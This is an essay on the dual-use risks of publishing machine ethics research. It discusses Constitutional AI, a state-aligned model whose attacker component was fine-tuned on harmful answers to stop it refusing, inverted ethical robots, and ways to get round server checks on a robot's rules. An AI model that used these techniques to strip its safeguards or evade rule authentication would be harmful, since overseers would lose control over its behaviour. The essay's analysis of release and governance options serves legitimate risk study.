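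The rules retained from the published datasets made up 71,411 of the 262,089 in the first version of the corpus, about 27%. Without those datasets, Wu and colleagues would still have had most of the corpus, but with fewer rules about personal conduct. This is also not a case of inversion. They object that the existing datasets conflict with Chinese values on subjects such as suicide, abortion and firearms, and researchers in any country might reasonably want a dataset that reflects local norms. But a government with worse intentions could filter a dataset in the same way.

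Defenders are better able to counter legitimation. Weapons makers could cite Arkin's publications, but critics could also learn from them about the override, the importance scale and the assumption that somebody else would solve target identification. If he had kept the design secret, an army could still have announced that its robots had an ethical governor, and critics would have had much less to examine.

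The risk of legitimation is greatest when a claim is made public without the details behind it. A company can do this with a press release and no paper. Once somebody has made the claim, publishing the details probably does more good than harm, though criticism still has to reach the people making the decision. The first paper on a subject is harder to judge, because it may be what makes the claim respectable.

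How much risk is added by publishing a module that generates explanations depends on what a general language model can already do. People rated GPT-4o's moral advice above that of a professional philosopher, so the owner of a harmful care robot could ask such a model for a justification that a patient's family would accept. Safety training might make the model refuse an openly malicious request, but an owner who wanted only a true and respectable reason, as in the example of the bank, would not need to reveal any malice.

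Publishing a module that explains a controller's decisions could add to the risk if the module kept thousands of explanations consistent with one another, as LaundryML's rule lists do for lending decisions, or if it came with evidence about which explanations made operators comply. A module that can report only the controller's real reasons is of little use for deceiving people. The fairwashing papers probably also helped auditors by describing the deception they should look for.

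### Constitutional AI and its authors' warning

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe how their company, Anthropic, trained a language model to be harmless using a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. This method provides a more concrete test because they discussed dual use when they published it, and other developers have had almost four years to use it.

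"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method that starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which would often comply with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer without it. In the new version, the model calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers repeat this with principles drawn at random from a written constitution, then fine-tune a model on the final answers.

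The fine-tuned model next writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model uses one of the principles to pick the better answer in each pair. The researchers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, then apply reinforcement learning as they would with ordinary human feedback. Learning from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, but Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness, only 16 principles. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than those trained with human feedback.

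A developer can change what the model learns by rewriting the list of principles, without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for developing the method. When too much training made their models preachy, they reworded the principles, and the behaviour seemed to improve. They also expected that others could use the method to change a model's personality or its answers to particular kinds of question.

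"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that methods that make it easier to train models to behave as their creators intend "also make it easier to train pernicious systems". It says the stage in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answers may be particularly accessible, because it doesn't require an efficient system for reinforcement learning. It also warns that developers who need less human feedback might deploy models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

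Having fewer human observers could also help someone who intends to do harm. Someone who needed tens of thousands of labels to train a model to swindle pensioners would have to hire people to write them, and some of those people would refuse or tell others. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human agents often refused requests to cheat that language models complied with. Constitutional AI could let the swindler train the model without most of those people.

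Bai and colleagues did not train a model on a harmful constitution, so their warning was a prediction. Such a model might not follow all of its harmful principles equally well. *C3AI* (2025), which presents a framework for writing and testing constitutions, reports that models trained on constitutions follow some principles well and others poorly.

The paper probably did help people who might misuse its method, but only temporarily. Bai and colleagues called the method an extension of learning from human feedback, and they described earlier work on self-criticism as "very similar" to their first stage, so other laboratories would probably have developed something like it before long. For a smaller team, the public repository of prompts and principles released with the paper may have saved more work than the idea itself. Defenders could do little in response, because they cannot interfere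 with a model that someone else is training in private.

A developer today has less need of the 2022 paper. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) describes a way to get an already trained model to follow written principles by having it reason about them after drafting an answer. The method requires no further training or data, and it works even when the principles are quite different from those emphasised in the model's original training. Bell and colleagues report that it is particularly good at preventing rare but serious violations. Someone with a list of harmful principles could try the same technique, although a model with strong safety training might refuse to follow them.

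### What other people did with the method

Some of the later uses are clearly benign. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) built directly on the method and asked members of the public to help write the principles. *C3AI* found that 15 of 58 principles were enough to make an effective constitution.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the Chinese company DeepSeek also used Constitutional AI, for tasks where its developers couldn't write a program to check the answers. The model voted on its own outputs, and the developers used the votes as feedback. They say that adding "constitutional inputs" let them steer the model toward the constitution, but the report doesn't name the principles.

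Chinese developers have a legal reason to train models on official values. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, they must fine-tune their models to match the socialist core values and Beijing's standard of political correctness to register them with the internet regulator. The Diplomat (2025) describes the socialist core values as 12 values that the Communist Party canonised in 2012. It considers them too vague to help developers much, and reports that regulators have supplied further guidance.

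These facts don't show that DeepSeek used Anthropic's method to train its model to follow the party line, though it may have. The developers could have used the constitution only to improve the model's general helpfulness. They could have met the political requirements without any alignment research, for example with a keyword filter like the one ChinaTalk describes, which makes users restart a conversation when a sensitive name or topic comes up.

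The clearest example of training towards state-approved positions is a model called VC-LLM. Gao, Liu and colleagues trained it at Minzu University of China in Beijing to give consistent answers about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity (*Adversarial Alignment*, 2026). They first trained an open model on about 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news reports, government websites, policies and published books. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from sources such as foreign ministry spokespeople's remarks.

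In the last stage, three language models produced 64,238 more training examples. An "Attacker" wrote provocative questions and statements about sensitive subjects, an "Actor" answered them from the Chinese position, and a "Critic" discarded answers that were evasive, incomplete or contrary to the approved values.

Gao and colleagues used another language model to grade the results. It gave 5 points to an answer fully in line with mainstream Chinese values, 3 to a neutral one, and 1 to an answer that completely contradicted those values or contained false information.

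| Model | Average score in Chinese | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| VC-LLM before the last stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| VC-LLM | 4.80 | 4.59 |

One test item concerned the suppression of human rights in Xinjiang. GPT-4o answered that this might amount to crimes against humanity, while VC-LLM denied any such problem. VC-LLM's answer about a 1969 armed clash with the Soviet Union defended China's conduct but got the time and place of the fighting wrong.

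Gao and colleagues regard this work as value alignment. A model can reflect a country's values without harming anyone, but one that denies reported abuses of a minority can help persuade people to accept those abuses, which is a harmful use however its makers describe it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, whose main concern is far more powerful future systems, suggest that current systems might also face a tradeoff between alignment and misuse, though with less severe consequences. VC-LLM looks like an example of that tradeoff.

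The last stage resembles Constitutional AI, because language models both write the training examples and judge them against prescribed values. Gao and colleagues, who trained VC-LLM on state values, do not say they used the method, and they cite an earlier Anthropic paper on learning from human feedback rather than *Constitutional AI*. DeepSeek's developers say they used Constitutional AI but do not connect it with state values.

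### What publication caused

VC-LLM came after *Constitutional AI* but was not necessarily a result of it. The demand for such models came from the Chinese state, which would have wanted politically reliable chatbots even if Anthropic had published nothing. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) report in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* that by 2024 China had a clear legal framework for language models, with technical requirements and a testing scheme.

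Other publications contributed directly. Gao and colleagues stopped the Attacker from refusing to write hostile material by fine-tuning it on harmful answers from Safe RLHF, a public dataset that other researchers had made for training safer models. They clearly used the dataset, but it probably helped only modestly, because they could have written or generated such answers themselves.

Releasing a model's weights can spread values without anyone reading a paper. Ito and Takaguchi studied Chinese models with public weights that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market, and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political correctness. The companies had presumably not set out to promote the Communist Party's views. The views spread through the released models, so withholding papers about the training method would have made no difference.

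Better evidence of causation would come from developers who had tried and failed to train a harmful model before they read the paper. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they ask teams of similar skill to train a model towards a harmless but unusual set of values, give only half the teams the paper, and compare how long they take. The method is now so widely known that such an experiment would work only with a new paper.

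Gao and colleagues published their dataset. They also used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, and raised that model's average score in English from 3.31 to 4.87. Anyone who wants a model with these political positions can now skip generating 64,238 examples. The dataset gives much more definite help than any that *Constitutional AI* gave to VC-LLM.

### The dispute over pursuing machine ethics at all

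If machine ethics research brings little benefit, even slight help to people who would misuse it could be a good reason not to publish it, or not to do it. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for building moral machines "do not withstand closer inspection". Formosa and Ryan wrote the fullest reply, *Making Moral Machines*. They take the critics' focus on safety to mean that engineers should build only what Moor called implicit ethical agents, which behave acceptably without reasoning about ethics.

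Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise several doubts about going further. People struggle to define ethics in a form that a computer can use and will never agree on which ethical theory to program. They also want robots to serve them, but it might be wrong to keep a true moral agent as a slave.

The objection about slavery is the least troubling. Formosa and Ryan reply that simple moral machines would have no important moral status, and that most robots, such as vacuum cleaners, don't need moral abilities.

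On disagreement, they point out that a machine for one kind of work doesn't need a complete theory of ethics. Medicine and war already have principles that most practitioners accept. A defender of machine ethics can add that leaving ethical reasoning out of the machine doesn't avoid the ethical decision. If a patient refuses medicine and the robot follows a fixed rule, someone who didn't know the patient has already decided how much the refusal should count. This seems to be the best answer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They could still reply that the robot should call a nurse, and they would often be right when one is available.

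Formosa and Ryan's answer to the problem of defining ethics is weaker. They point out that computers learned to play Go like experts even though nobody can write down explicit rules for doing so, and they suggest that something similar may become true of morality. But a program can learn Go from the results of games because each game has an agreed winner, while moral training data contains only the judgements of whoever supplied it, as the filtering of the Western datasets shows.

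To show that a basic moral machine is already feasible, one paper describes a driverless car that can't avoid a crash. The car counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because its designers want to maximise total happiness. The paper leaves open whether anyone should build it. Reversing the comparison would make the car swerve into the lane with more pedestrians. A car that only braked as hard as it could would have no comparison to reverse.

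Formosa and Ryan conclude that there are strong reasons to continue developing moral machines responsibly. They want to replace blanket arguments for or against such machines with a discussion of which kinds are appropriate, in which contexts and for which purposes. This approach suits deployment, since a hospital can approve a care robot for one ward and forbid it elsewhere. It suits publication less well, because once a paper about the robot is public, its authors can't confine the method to hospitals. Good reasons to build the robot therefore don't by themselves justify publishing everything about it.

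Winfield changed his mind between 2016 and 2018 for a different reason. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he wrote that the most serious risk was that someone could hack the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons. In the inequality, H would then be so large that even a slight increase in the chance of success would matter.

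Hackers could defeat the proposed secure server by stealing the authentication keys. But if they had no key, a robot whose rules failed the server's check would fall back to operating without explicit ethics.

The fallback may be a better defence than Winfield allows. A hacker who tampered with the rules but had no key would be left with an ordinary car, which Winfield considers far harder to turn into a weapon. The fallback would not stop a hacker with a stolen key, but it would make a fleet-wide attack depend on key theft, which companies already have reason to guard against.

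Winfield's argument is also about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, not about studying or publishing it. He and Vanderelst published the inverted robot and presented it at a conference. He thought the reputational damage from being caught would significantly deter manufacturers from secretly adding unethical behaviour. That deterrent works only if outsiders know enough about ethical controllers to catch a manufacturer doing this.

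Cave and colleagues take a position between Winfield's and that of Formosa and Ryan. They think there are good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but they want researchers to work more on its risks, and they note that research resources are limited. They see ethical reasoning in machines as a means to ethical alignment, so if a project can't show better behaviour than ordinary safety engineering would produce, it has little benefit to set against even a small uplift.

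## What authors, reviewers and publishers can disclose or withhold

Authors who decide to publish must still choose what to release, because a machine ethics project may produce code, trained weights, labelled cases, test scenarios and records of how people reacted to the machine, as well as a paper. Someone who wants to misuse the work may want only one of these, which may not be the one a critic needs.

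The options below are listed roughly from most to least open. Structured access means letting others use or study a system under set conditions without giving them its code or weights.

| Option | Who usually decides | What stays back | Routes it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The authors | Nothing | None |
| Full release with a misuse statement | The authors, sometimes because a conference asks | Nothing | Legitimation, if people read the statement |
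| Method only | The authors or their employer | Code, data or weights | Inversion and persuasion, if the missing part is hard to rebuild |
| Staged release | The authors or their employer | Stronger versions, for a while | Inversion and persuasion, for a while |
| Structured access | Whoever runs the system | Code or weights | Inversion and persuasion by people who fail the conditions |
| Restrictive licence | The copyright holder | Permission for some uses | Any route, if the misuser obeys the licence |
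| Non-publication | The authors, employer or funder | Everything | Inversion and persuasion, until somebody else publishes |

### Releasing everything

Full release preserves reproducibility and suits most of what machine ethics produces. In *Verifiable autonomy*, Bremner (2019) published the data from experiments in which a Nao robot chose its actions by a code of ethics while an "ethical black box" recorded its reasoning. The licence lets anyone reuse the data with credit, even commercially. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, released the files for formally verifying the same kind of robot. A sceptic can use these files to look for mistakes in the proof, while a misuser would gain very little from them.

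Full release is risky when one of the files solves a problem that was holding a misuser back, such as how to predict which patients will believe a robot. Authors can't recall a dataset once strangers have copied it, so when they are unsure, it makes sense to start by releasing less, since they can still release the rest later.

A misuse statement describes a system's foreseeable misuses and the purposes it is unsuitable for, without withholding any of the research. It can't prevent inversion, because anyone intent on misuse can ignore it, and it may suggest misuses to a few people. It is more likely to help against legitimation, because critics can quote it.

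A paper can state what its model is meant to do, but the statement is less useful if the rest of the project undermines it. Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives moral judgements on everyday situations. It calls driving a friend to the airport in the morning "helpful", but doing so drunk "irresponsible". *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced it, presents Delphi as a descriptive model, which reports people's moral views without claiming that they are right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a moral judgement inherently tells people what they ought to do, so a system that produces new ones also creates and reinforces norms. It adds that Delphi's developers had suggested using the model to "reason about equity and inclusion".

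The critics have the stronger argument, at least about how people will use such a model. Someone who asks Delphi whether to report a colleague probably wants advice, not a survey result. A company could also quote the suggestion about equity in a brochure and leave out the word "descriptive".

### Publishing the method without the code, data or weights

The usual compromise is to publish the paper but withhold the code. This works only if the text doesn't already contain what a misuser needs, and in machine ethics it often does.

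The inverted shell-game robot is a good example. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint gave no working address for its code, their 2018 paper has no statement about data or code, and the university's record of the 2018 paper lists no deposit. So probably no one could ever download the code for the aggressive robot, but both versions print the scoring rule.

The missing code mainly hinders people who want to repeat the experiment, because they must rebuild the software. They could start from the data and code for a similar Ethical Layer, for which a companion paper (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) gives a public web address. The robot in that paper ranks a person's safety above obedience and obedience above its own survival.

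Arkin's public technical reports describe the ethical governor in enough detail for critics to examine its design, but anyone with only the reports would have to write the software before running it.

It usually makes more sense to withhold trained weights and data than a controller's code. The weights and data can take months to produce, and a paper can explain how its authors made them without sparing readers that work. Critics must then take the results on trust, unless an independent person gets to check them.

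### Staged release

In a staged release, developers publish a weaker version first, watch how people use it, and publish stronger versions later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes between February and November. A care-robot team could similarly release a module that explains scheduling decisions before one that explains why a patient should take medicine.

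Staged release reduces reproducibility only for a time. The delay is useful only if somebody is looking for misuse and the developers have decided what would make them stop the release. Otherwise, it just postpones full release. Staged release can also fail because another team builds the stronger version before the developers release it, as happened to OpenAI.

### Structured access

Delphi's developers made some materials public and restricted access to others. Their public code repository includes scripts and a datasheet describing the training data. Anyone who wants the data itself, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, must fill in a form, and anyone who wants the model's weights, or wants to send it questions automatically, must email the lead author.

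The form probably does very little to limit access. *Can machines learn morality?* explains that the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements come from existing datasets, so an applicant who was refused could use those instead. Restricting the weights limits access more, since training Delphi took work. But the developers started from Unicorn, an existing model with 11 billion parameters, so a well-equipped team could train something similar.

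How much this arrangement limits critics depends on the criticism. *A Word on Machine Ethics* appeared about a month after the preprint, and its argument about norms required only the text. For *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) needed Delphi's answers to standard morality questionnaires. They tested whether the model had learned consistent principles and found that, with some inconsistencies, it tended to reflect the moral outlook of the groups whose members had labelled its data. This finding is useful because people might take Delphi for a neutral judge. Finding the internal features behind its answers, as researchers have done with other language models, would require the weights.

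*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) came out in peer-reviewed form more than three years after the preprint, and long after all of this had happened. A journal that wanted to withhold something would have been too late.

Structured access depends on the gatekeeper. A busy researcher may stop answering emails or help friends sooner than critics. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, avoided this by offering a ready-to-run copy of their system on request and putting the code in a public repository. A gatekeeper may also approve a misuser who writes a plausible letter. If a system answers unlimited questions, a patient user can collect the answers and train an imitation on them.

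None of this does much about legitimation. In fact, a company could present its approved access as an endorsement unless the conditions forbid it.

### Restrictive licences

A licence lets people have a file but forbids certain uses of it. The licence that Vanderelst and Winfield named in 2016, Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike, forbids uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment. It also requires people who share a modified version to do so on the same terms.

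A licence with non-commercial and ShareAlike conditions is poorly suited to preventing these misuses. A contractor that sold a weapon containing the code would breach the licence, but an army's own laboratory might not, because it isn't selling anything. The ShareAlike condition wouldn't apply to a swindler who modifies a care robot and doesn't share the modified code. Copyright also protects the code as written but not the method, so anyone may read the paper and write their own version.

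Some newer licences, such as the Responsible AI Licences, forbid particular uses. They are closer to what an author worried about misuse wants, but the copyright holder can enforce them only after discovering a breach, and only if they can afford legal action. Criminals will ignore these licences, so they mainly restrict honest companies, including some that would have done no harm.

Licences may be more useful against legitimation than against inversion. The widely used three-clause BSD licence forbids using the copyright holder's name without permission to promote products derived from the code. A weapons maker could still put a university's ethics module in a drone, but it couldn't advertise the drone as endorsed by the university. This restriction doesn't hinder other researchers, but it also doesn't stop the company from truthfully citing the paper.

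### Not publishing

Not publishing is the only option that withholds the idea itself. It makes most sense when the idea is hard to find, few people are close to finding it, and misuse would cause severe harm.

Withholding research also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) summarises the objections that Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope raised in 2009 to forbidding lines of research. They argued that nobody can enforce such a ban internationally, that laws go out of date as the science changes, that people can't reliably predict which results will be harmful, and that interested parties may misuse the law. They preferred to forbid the misuse of research, and if publication had to be limited, they wanted the research community to set the limits.

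Voluntary self-restraint avoids some of these problems, but it still requires predicting how the research could be misused. It also does little to stop organizations from using machine ethics to make harmful systems look acceptable. Secrecy can even help them, since an army can refuse to answer questions about its ethics module by saying that the module is classified.

### What language researchers say they do

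What authors disclose or withhold depends largely on whether they think about misuse at all. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the field that builds language software. They advertised the survey on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, only 48 completed it. Kaffee and colleagues discarded the other responses, most of which contained little beyond demographic details.

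Their results suggest a gap between concern and action:

- 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always.
- 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. The commonest precaution, which 22.7% took, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse.
- 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse, and 14% had no access to such support.

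These figures are rough. Even a random sample of 48 would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around the 46%, and this sample wasn't random. Nearly all the participants worked in Europe or North America. Not all of them were sympathetic (one wrote, "Please don't ruin science"), but people who cared about misuse were probably more likely to finish. If so, the true share who take no precautions may be higher.

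Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Ethics research scored 4.1, second only to applications at 4.3 among the 11 areas with at least three answers. The harms respondents associated with ethics research included surveillance, oppression and "ethics washing", which is close to legitimation. The order of the areas means little with so few answers, but people who work on ethics did not consider their own subject safe.

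Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions. The first five ask whether:

- the authors have stated the intended use of what they created
- a company or government could use it for surveillance
- anyone could use it for military purposes
- anyone could use it to harm or oppress people, especially marginalised groups
- anyone could use it to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation

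The other three questions are whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution gave them ethics training that covered misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it.

Kaffee and colleagues left out ethics washing because they thought it concerned only some parts of the field. That is reasonable for a general checklist, but someone who has built an ethics module for a weapon could answer all eight questions without considering legitimation, though the military question would at least make them stop and think. Machine ethics needs one more question: could someone cite this work as evidence that a system is safe or ethical in conditions where nobody has tested it?

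Their definition of dual use has a similar gap. They define it as malicious reuse of artefacts developed without harmful intent. They count only what they call violence as harm, and exclude "sanction", which is violence that those in power consider justified. A government that bought a weapon because of its ethics module would presumably consider its use justified. On a strict reading, the definition would therefore exclude the harm if the module succeeded in legitimising the weapon's use.

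Kaffee and colleagues call their checklist a starting point. They cite criticism by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who make the software.

### What conferences ask for

Conferences can make thousands of authors answer ethical questions about their work. According to Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *ETHICS WHITEPAPER*, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS evaluates submitted papers for ethical concerns, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a checklist to guide authors through ethical issues.

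NeurIPS first required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the following year. The 2025 version asked whether a paper discussed its possible negative effects on society, and whether the authors had safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no if they gave a reason. Basic researchers didn't have to come up with remote dangers, but they were supposed to point out any direct path to a harmful application. A paper on an ethical controller that becomes aggressive when someone adds a minus sign would have such a path to disclose.

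The same checklist asked whether authors had provided open access to their data and code. An author who withholds weights to prevent misuse may therefore have to cite their answer about misuse to explain their answer about open access. This is good because it makes the author give a reason for secrecy.

ACL's checklist includes a question about whether authors discussed the potential risks of their work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required an impact statement in 2025 but provided a standard sentence for authors who saw nothing worth highlighting. Conferences revise their rules often, so authors should follow the current call for papers.

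There is little direct evidence that these rules change what people release. Kaffee and colleagues ran their survey two years after NeurIPS introduced impact statements, and nearly a third of their respondents did nothing to prevent misuse. The survey doesn't show what respondents would have done without the rules. Some counted an ethics statement as their precaution, which suggests that researchers can satisfy a rule by adding a paragraph without changing what they release.

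Reviewing research earlier looks more promising. Michael Bernstein and colleagues proposed an Ethics and Society Review board, which examines a project when researchers submit the proposal. According to Kaffee and colleagues, a trial found that the board's focus on ethics influenced the proposals. A proposal is easier to change than a finished paper, whose preprint may already be online. But nobody knows the results at the proposal stage, and Kaffee and colleagues point out that the potential harms are often clearer once the artefacts exist.

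In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, made recommendations for both stages in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It wanted researchers to disclose more in their papers and to treat discussion of consequences as normal. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences earlier and to commend people who identify harmful ones. It said conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors deal with consequences, and should set up a separate process to judge risky papers.

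The advice about commending people is important because fewer people would report weaknesses if other researchers treated it as disloyalty. Vanderelst and Winfield, for example, drew attention to a weakness in their own line of work. A separate process also makes sense, since an expert on robot navigation may know little about weapons sales. But the recommendations are voluntary and mainly about how to make decisions, so a team that followed them all would still have to decide which files to release.

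### One lenient author

Withholding a result fails if even one person who has it publishes it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, and each estimates its value with some error, the action happens if the most optimistic of them favours it. A harmful result may therefore become public even if almost everyone who has it correctly judges that it should be withheld.

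Suppose that ten teams each discover which arguments best persuade confused patients to obey a robot. Publishing the list would do more harm than good, and each team has only a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 20 teams, the chance is 64%. If the ten teams agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance would fall to about three in a million.

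That last figure is too optimistic in practice, because teams that read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote doesn't help when everyone has been persuaded by the same bad argument. A vote also requires the teams to know about each other and discuss the result without leaking it. Still, an author who is about to publish something that others have held back should at least ask them why.

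OpenAI alone couldn't decide when the capability of its largest GPT-2 model became public. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding that model, two computer scientists at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. They argued that OpenAI's model was so easy to replicate that withholding it achieved little. OpenAI released it in November. Gokaslan and Cohen's release isn't necessarily a case of the unilateralist's curse, because they may have been right.

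The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten co-authors, managers and reviewers must all approve a useful paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that someone blocks it. Requiring unanimous approval prevents some harmful releases but also blocks many good ones. A majority vote guards better against both mistakes.

The curse matters mainly for the few machine ethics results that are both difficult to obtain and useful to a misuser, because a single release of such a result can change what other people are able to do. Most machine ethics papers contain nothing secret, so the curse hardly affects them.

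### An ethical controller for rescue drones

A hypothetical laboratory has built an ethical controller for drones that search flooded towns. The controller predicts how long each stranded person can survive and decides whom a rescue boat should reach first. A loudspeaker tells people what to do and why. In 400 simulated floods, the controller chose the same person as a panel of rescue coordinators 92% of the time.

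The laboratory could decide separately about each thing it has produced:

| Artefact | Main worry | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, including the scoring rule | Someone reverses the rule to find the people least able to escape | Publish |
| Controller code | The same | Publish under a licence that forbids using the laboratory's name in advertising |
| Weights of the person-finding model | An armed drone uses them to find people who are hiding | Structured access for rescue services and researchers |
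| Video of real floods | It shows identifiable people in distress | Keep private and publish artificial scenes |
| The 400 test floods | A manufacturer tunes its product to them | Publish 300 and give 100 to an independent tester |
| Records of which messages persuaded people to leave home | Someone uses them to frighten or deceive people | Publish average results and let vetted researchers check the records |
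| Statement of what the laboratory did not test | It points to possible weaknesses | Publish in the abstract and with the code |

The scoring rule is the easiest item on the list to justify publishing, although it looks the most sinister. Anyone who can predict which people are weakest can work out a cruel use for that prediction without seeing the rule. Publishing the rule also lets people who might one day need rescuing object to it, for example if it favours the young over the old.

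Deciding whether to release the model's weights is harder. The model learned to spot people under branches, on roofs and half underwater, which is also what someone hunting refugees would want. A model that could only find a person standing in a field would give a misuser little help, because many models can already do that. Rescue services could run this model on a server or on locked equipment without having access to its weights. Restricting the weights would do little to prevent misuse if another laboratory had already released an equally good model.

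The records of messages deserve as much care as the model weights, although a committee looking for dangerous technology might overlook them. Average results, such as the finding that naming the nearest shelter helped, are useful to every rescue service, but a record of which wording worked on which frightened person is more useful for manipulation. Vetted researchers should still be able to see the records, because otherwise nobody could check whether the laboratory summarised them honestly.

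Suppose a maker of armed drones advertises that its product uses "peer-reviewed ethical technology" that agrees with human experts 92% of the time. The licence may prevent the company from naming the laboratory, but the number is true. Keeping the code secret would not affect the advertisement, and if the laboratory had published only a press release, a legislator would have no way to answer it.

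A good statement would make the answer clear, for example: "Everyone in our tests needed rescuing. We did not test whether the controller can tell a fighter from a civilian, and it contains no rules about using force." A journalist could quote this next to the advertisement without understanding the code. It is also better than a general warning against military use, which the manufacturer could dismiss as the authors' opinion. A buyer who reads this statement learns that evidence is missing.

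The statement should also explain the limits of the numbers. Even if none of the 400 simulated drones injured anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. The laboratory should also describe what happened in the 32 floods where the controller and the coordinators disagreed, because a different choice between two healthy adults is less serious than leaving a child behind.

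Nobody seems to have tested whether such statements reduce support for a weapon. An experiment could show people the manufacturer's advertisement and give only half of them the statement. The statement might do less than its authors hope, because buyers may never see it, and candour about a rescue drone could make the authors, and by association the weapon, seem more trustworthy. Putting the statement in the abstract would make buyers more likely to see it, since many people read nothing else. Reviewers could make this a condition of acceptance, and authors would only have to add two sentences.

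The statement could also help an attacker. If it included the fact that the person-finder always failed in smoke from burning tyres, someone could use that smoke to hide victims from rescuers. The laboratory could say publicly that it had not established reliable performance in smoke, and give the details to rescue services. Exact instructions for defeating the controller add little to the case against a misleading advertisement. Buyers most need to know which kinds of people, places and decisions were missing from the tests.

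## What law, funders and technical standards can control after publication

A laboratory has little control over how readers use a method it has published. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in 2016 that preventing the misuse of robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs governance frameworks backed by legislation. They thought that without these, ethical robots would increase malpractice rather than reduce it.

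Vanderelst and Winfield noted that weapons law and product liability already apply to robots, and someone who uses a care robot to cheat a pensioner commits fraud regardless of how the robot's controller works. Legislation, like engineering, cannot prevent all misuse, but it can require manufacturers to install safeguards and punish people who remove them.

### Checking the rules with a server

The safeguard Vanderelst and Winfield considered in 2016 was a secure server. A robot would have to connect to it to authenticate its ethical rules, and a failed check would disable the robot. They gave no protocol, but an engineer might build the check like this:

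1. An approved body examines the rules and stores their digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file.
2. When the robot starts, it computes the fingerprint of the rules it is carrying and sends this to the server.
3. If the fingerprints match, the server sends back a permission that nobody else can forge.
4. Without the permission, the robot won't run.

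Requiring a robot to get permission from a server that checks its scoring rule would catch a support engineer who added a minus sign to the rule. Vanderelst and Winfield thought this feasible but unlikely to deter "determined unethical designers, or hackers". A hacker might steal a key. Whoever builds the robot doesn't need one, because they can leave out the code that requests permission or connect the robot to a server that approves everything.

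A designer could even misuse a robot without changing its approved rules, by giving it false information. The shell-game robot's rule rewards keeping the player away from the wrong button, and the experimenters specified which button that was. If they had given the robot the opposite information, the ethical robot would have sent players to the wrong button, exactly as the aggressive one did, and its rules would still have passed the check. Authenticating all of the robot's software wouldn't prevent this, because the false information comes from outside the software.

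Disabling the robot also creates risks. A care robot might lose its connection and shut down while lifting a patient, and an attacker who blocked the server could stop every robot that relied on it. In the 2018 version, which Winfield described for Robohub, a failed check disables only the robot's ethics.

The server check therefore helps against inversion by outsiders but not by the manufacturer. It does nothing about persuasion, and it could make legitimation slightly worse, because "server-authenticated ethics" would sound impressive in marketing even though the check shows only that nobody has changed the rules, not that the rules are good.

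### Checking what the robot did

Charisi and colleagues describe an ethical black box, a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017. It would store the internal states of the ethics module and other relevant data so that accident investigators could find out why the robot made a bad decision. Charisi and colleagues want a single mandatory standard for driverless cars. They leave open how often the box should record, how much data it should keep and how to protect people's privacy.

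An auditor could also use the recordings to test a manufacturer's claim before an accident happens. If the manufacturer says that its robot always chooses the action with the best predicted outcome for the user, the auditor can apply the advertised scoring rule to the recorded predictions and check whether the robot took the highest-scoring action. The aggressive shell-game robot would fail this test because its log would show that it did nothing when pointing to the correct button had a far higher score.

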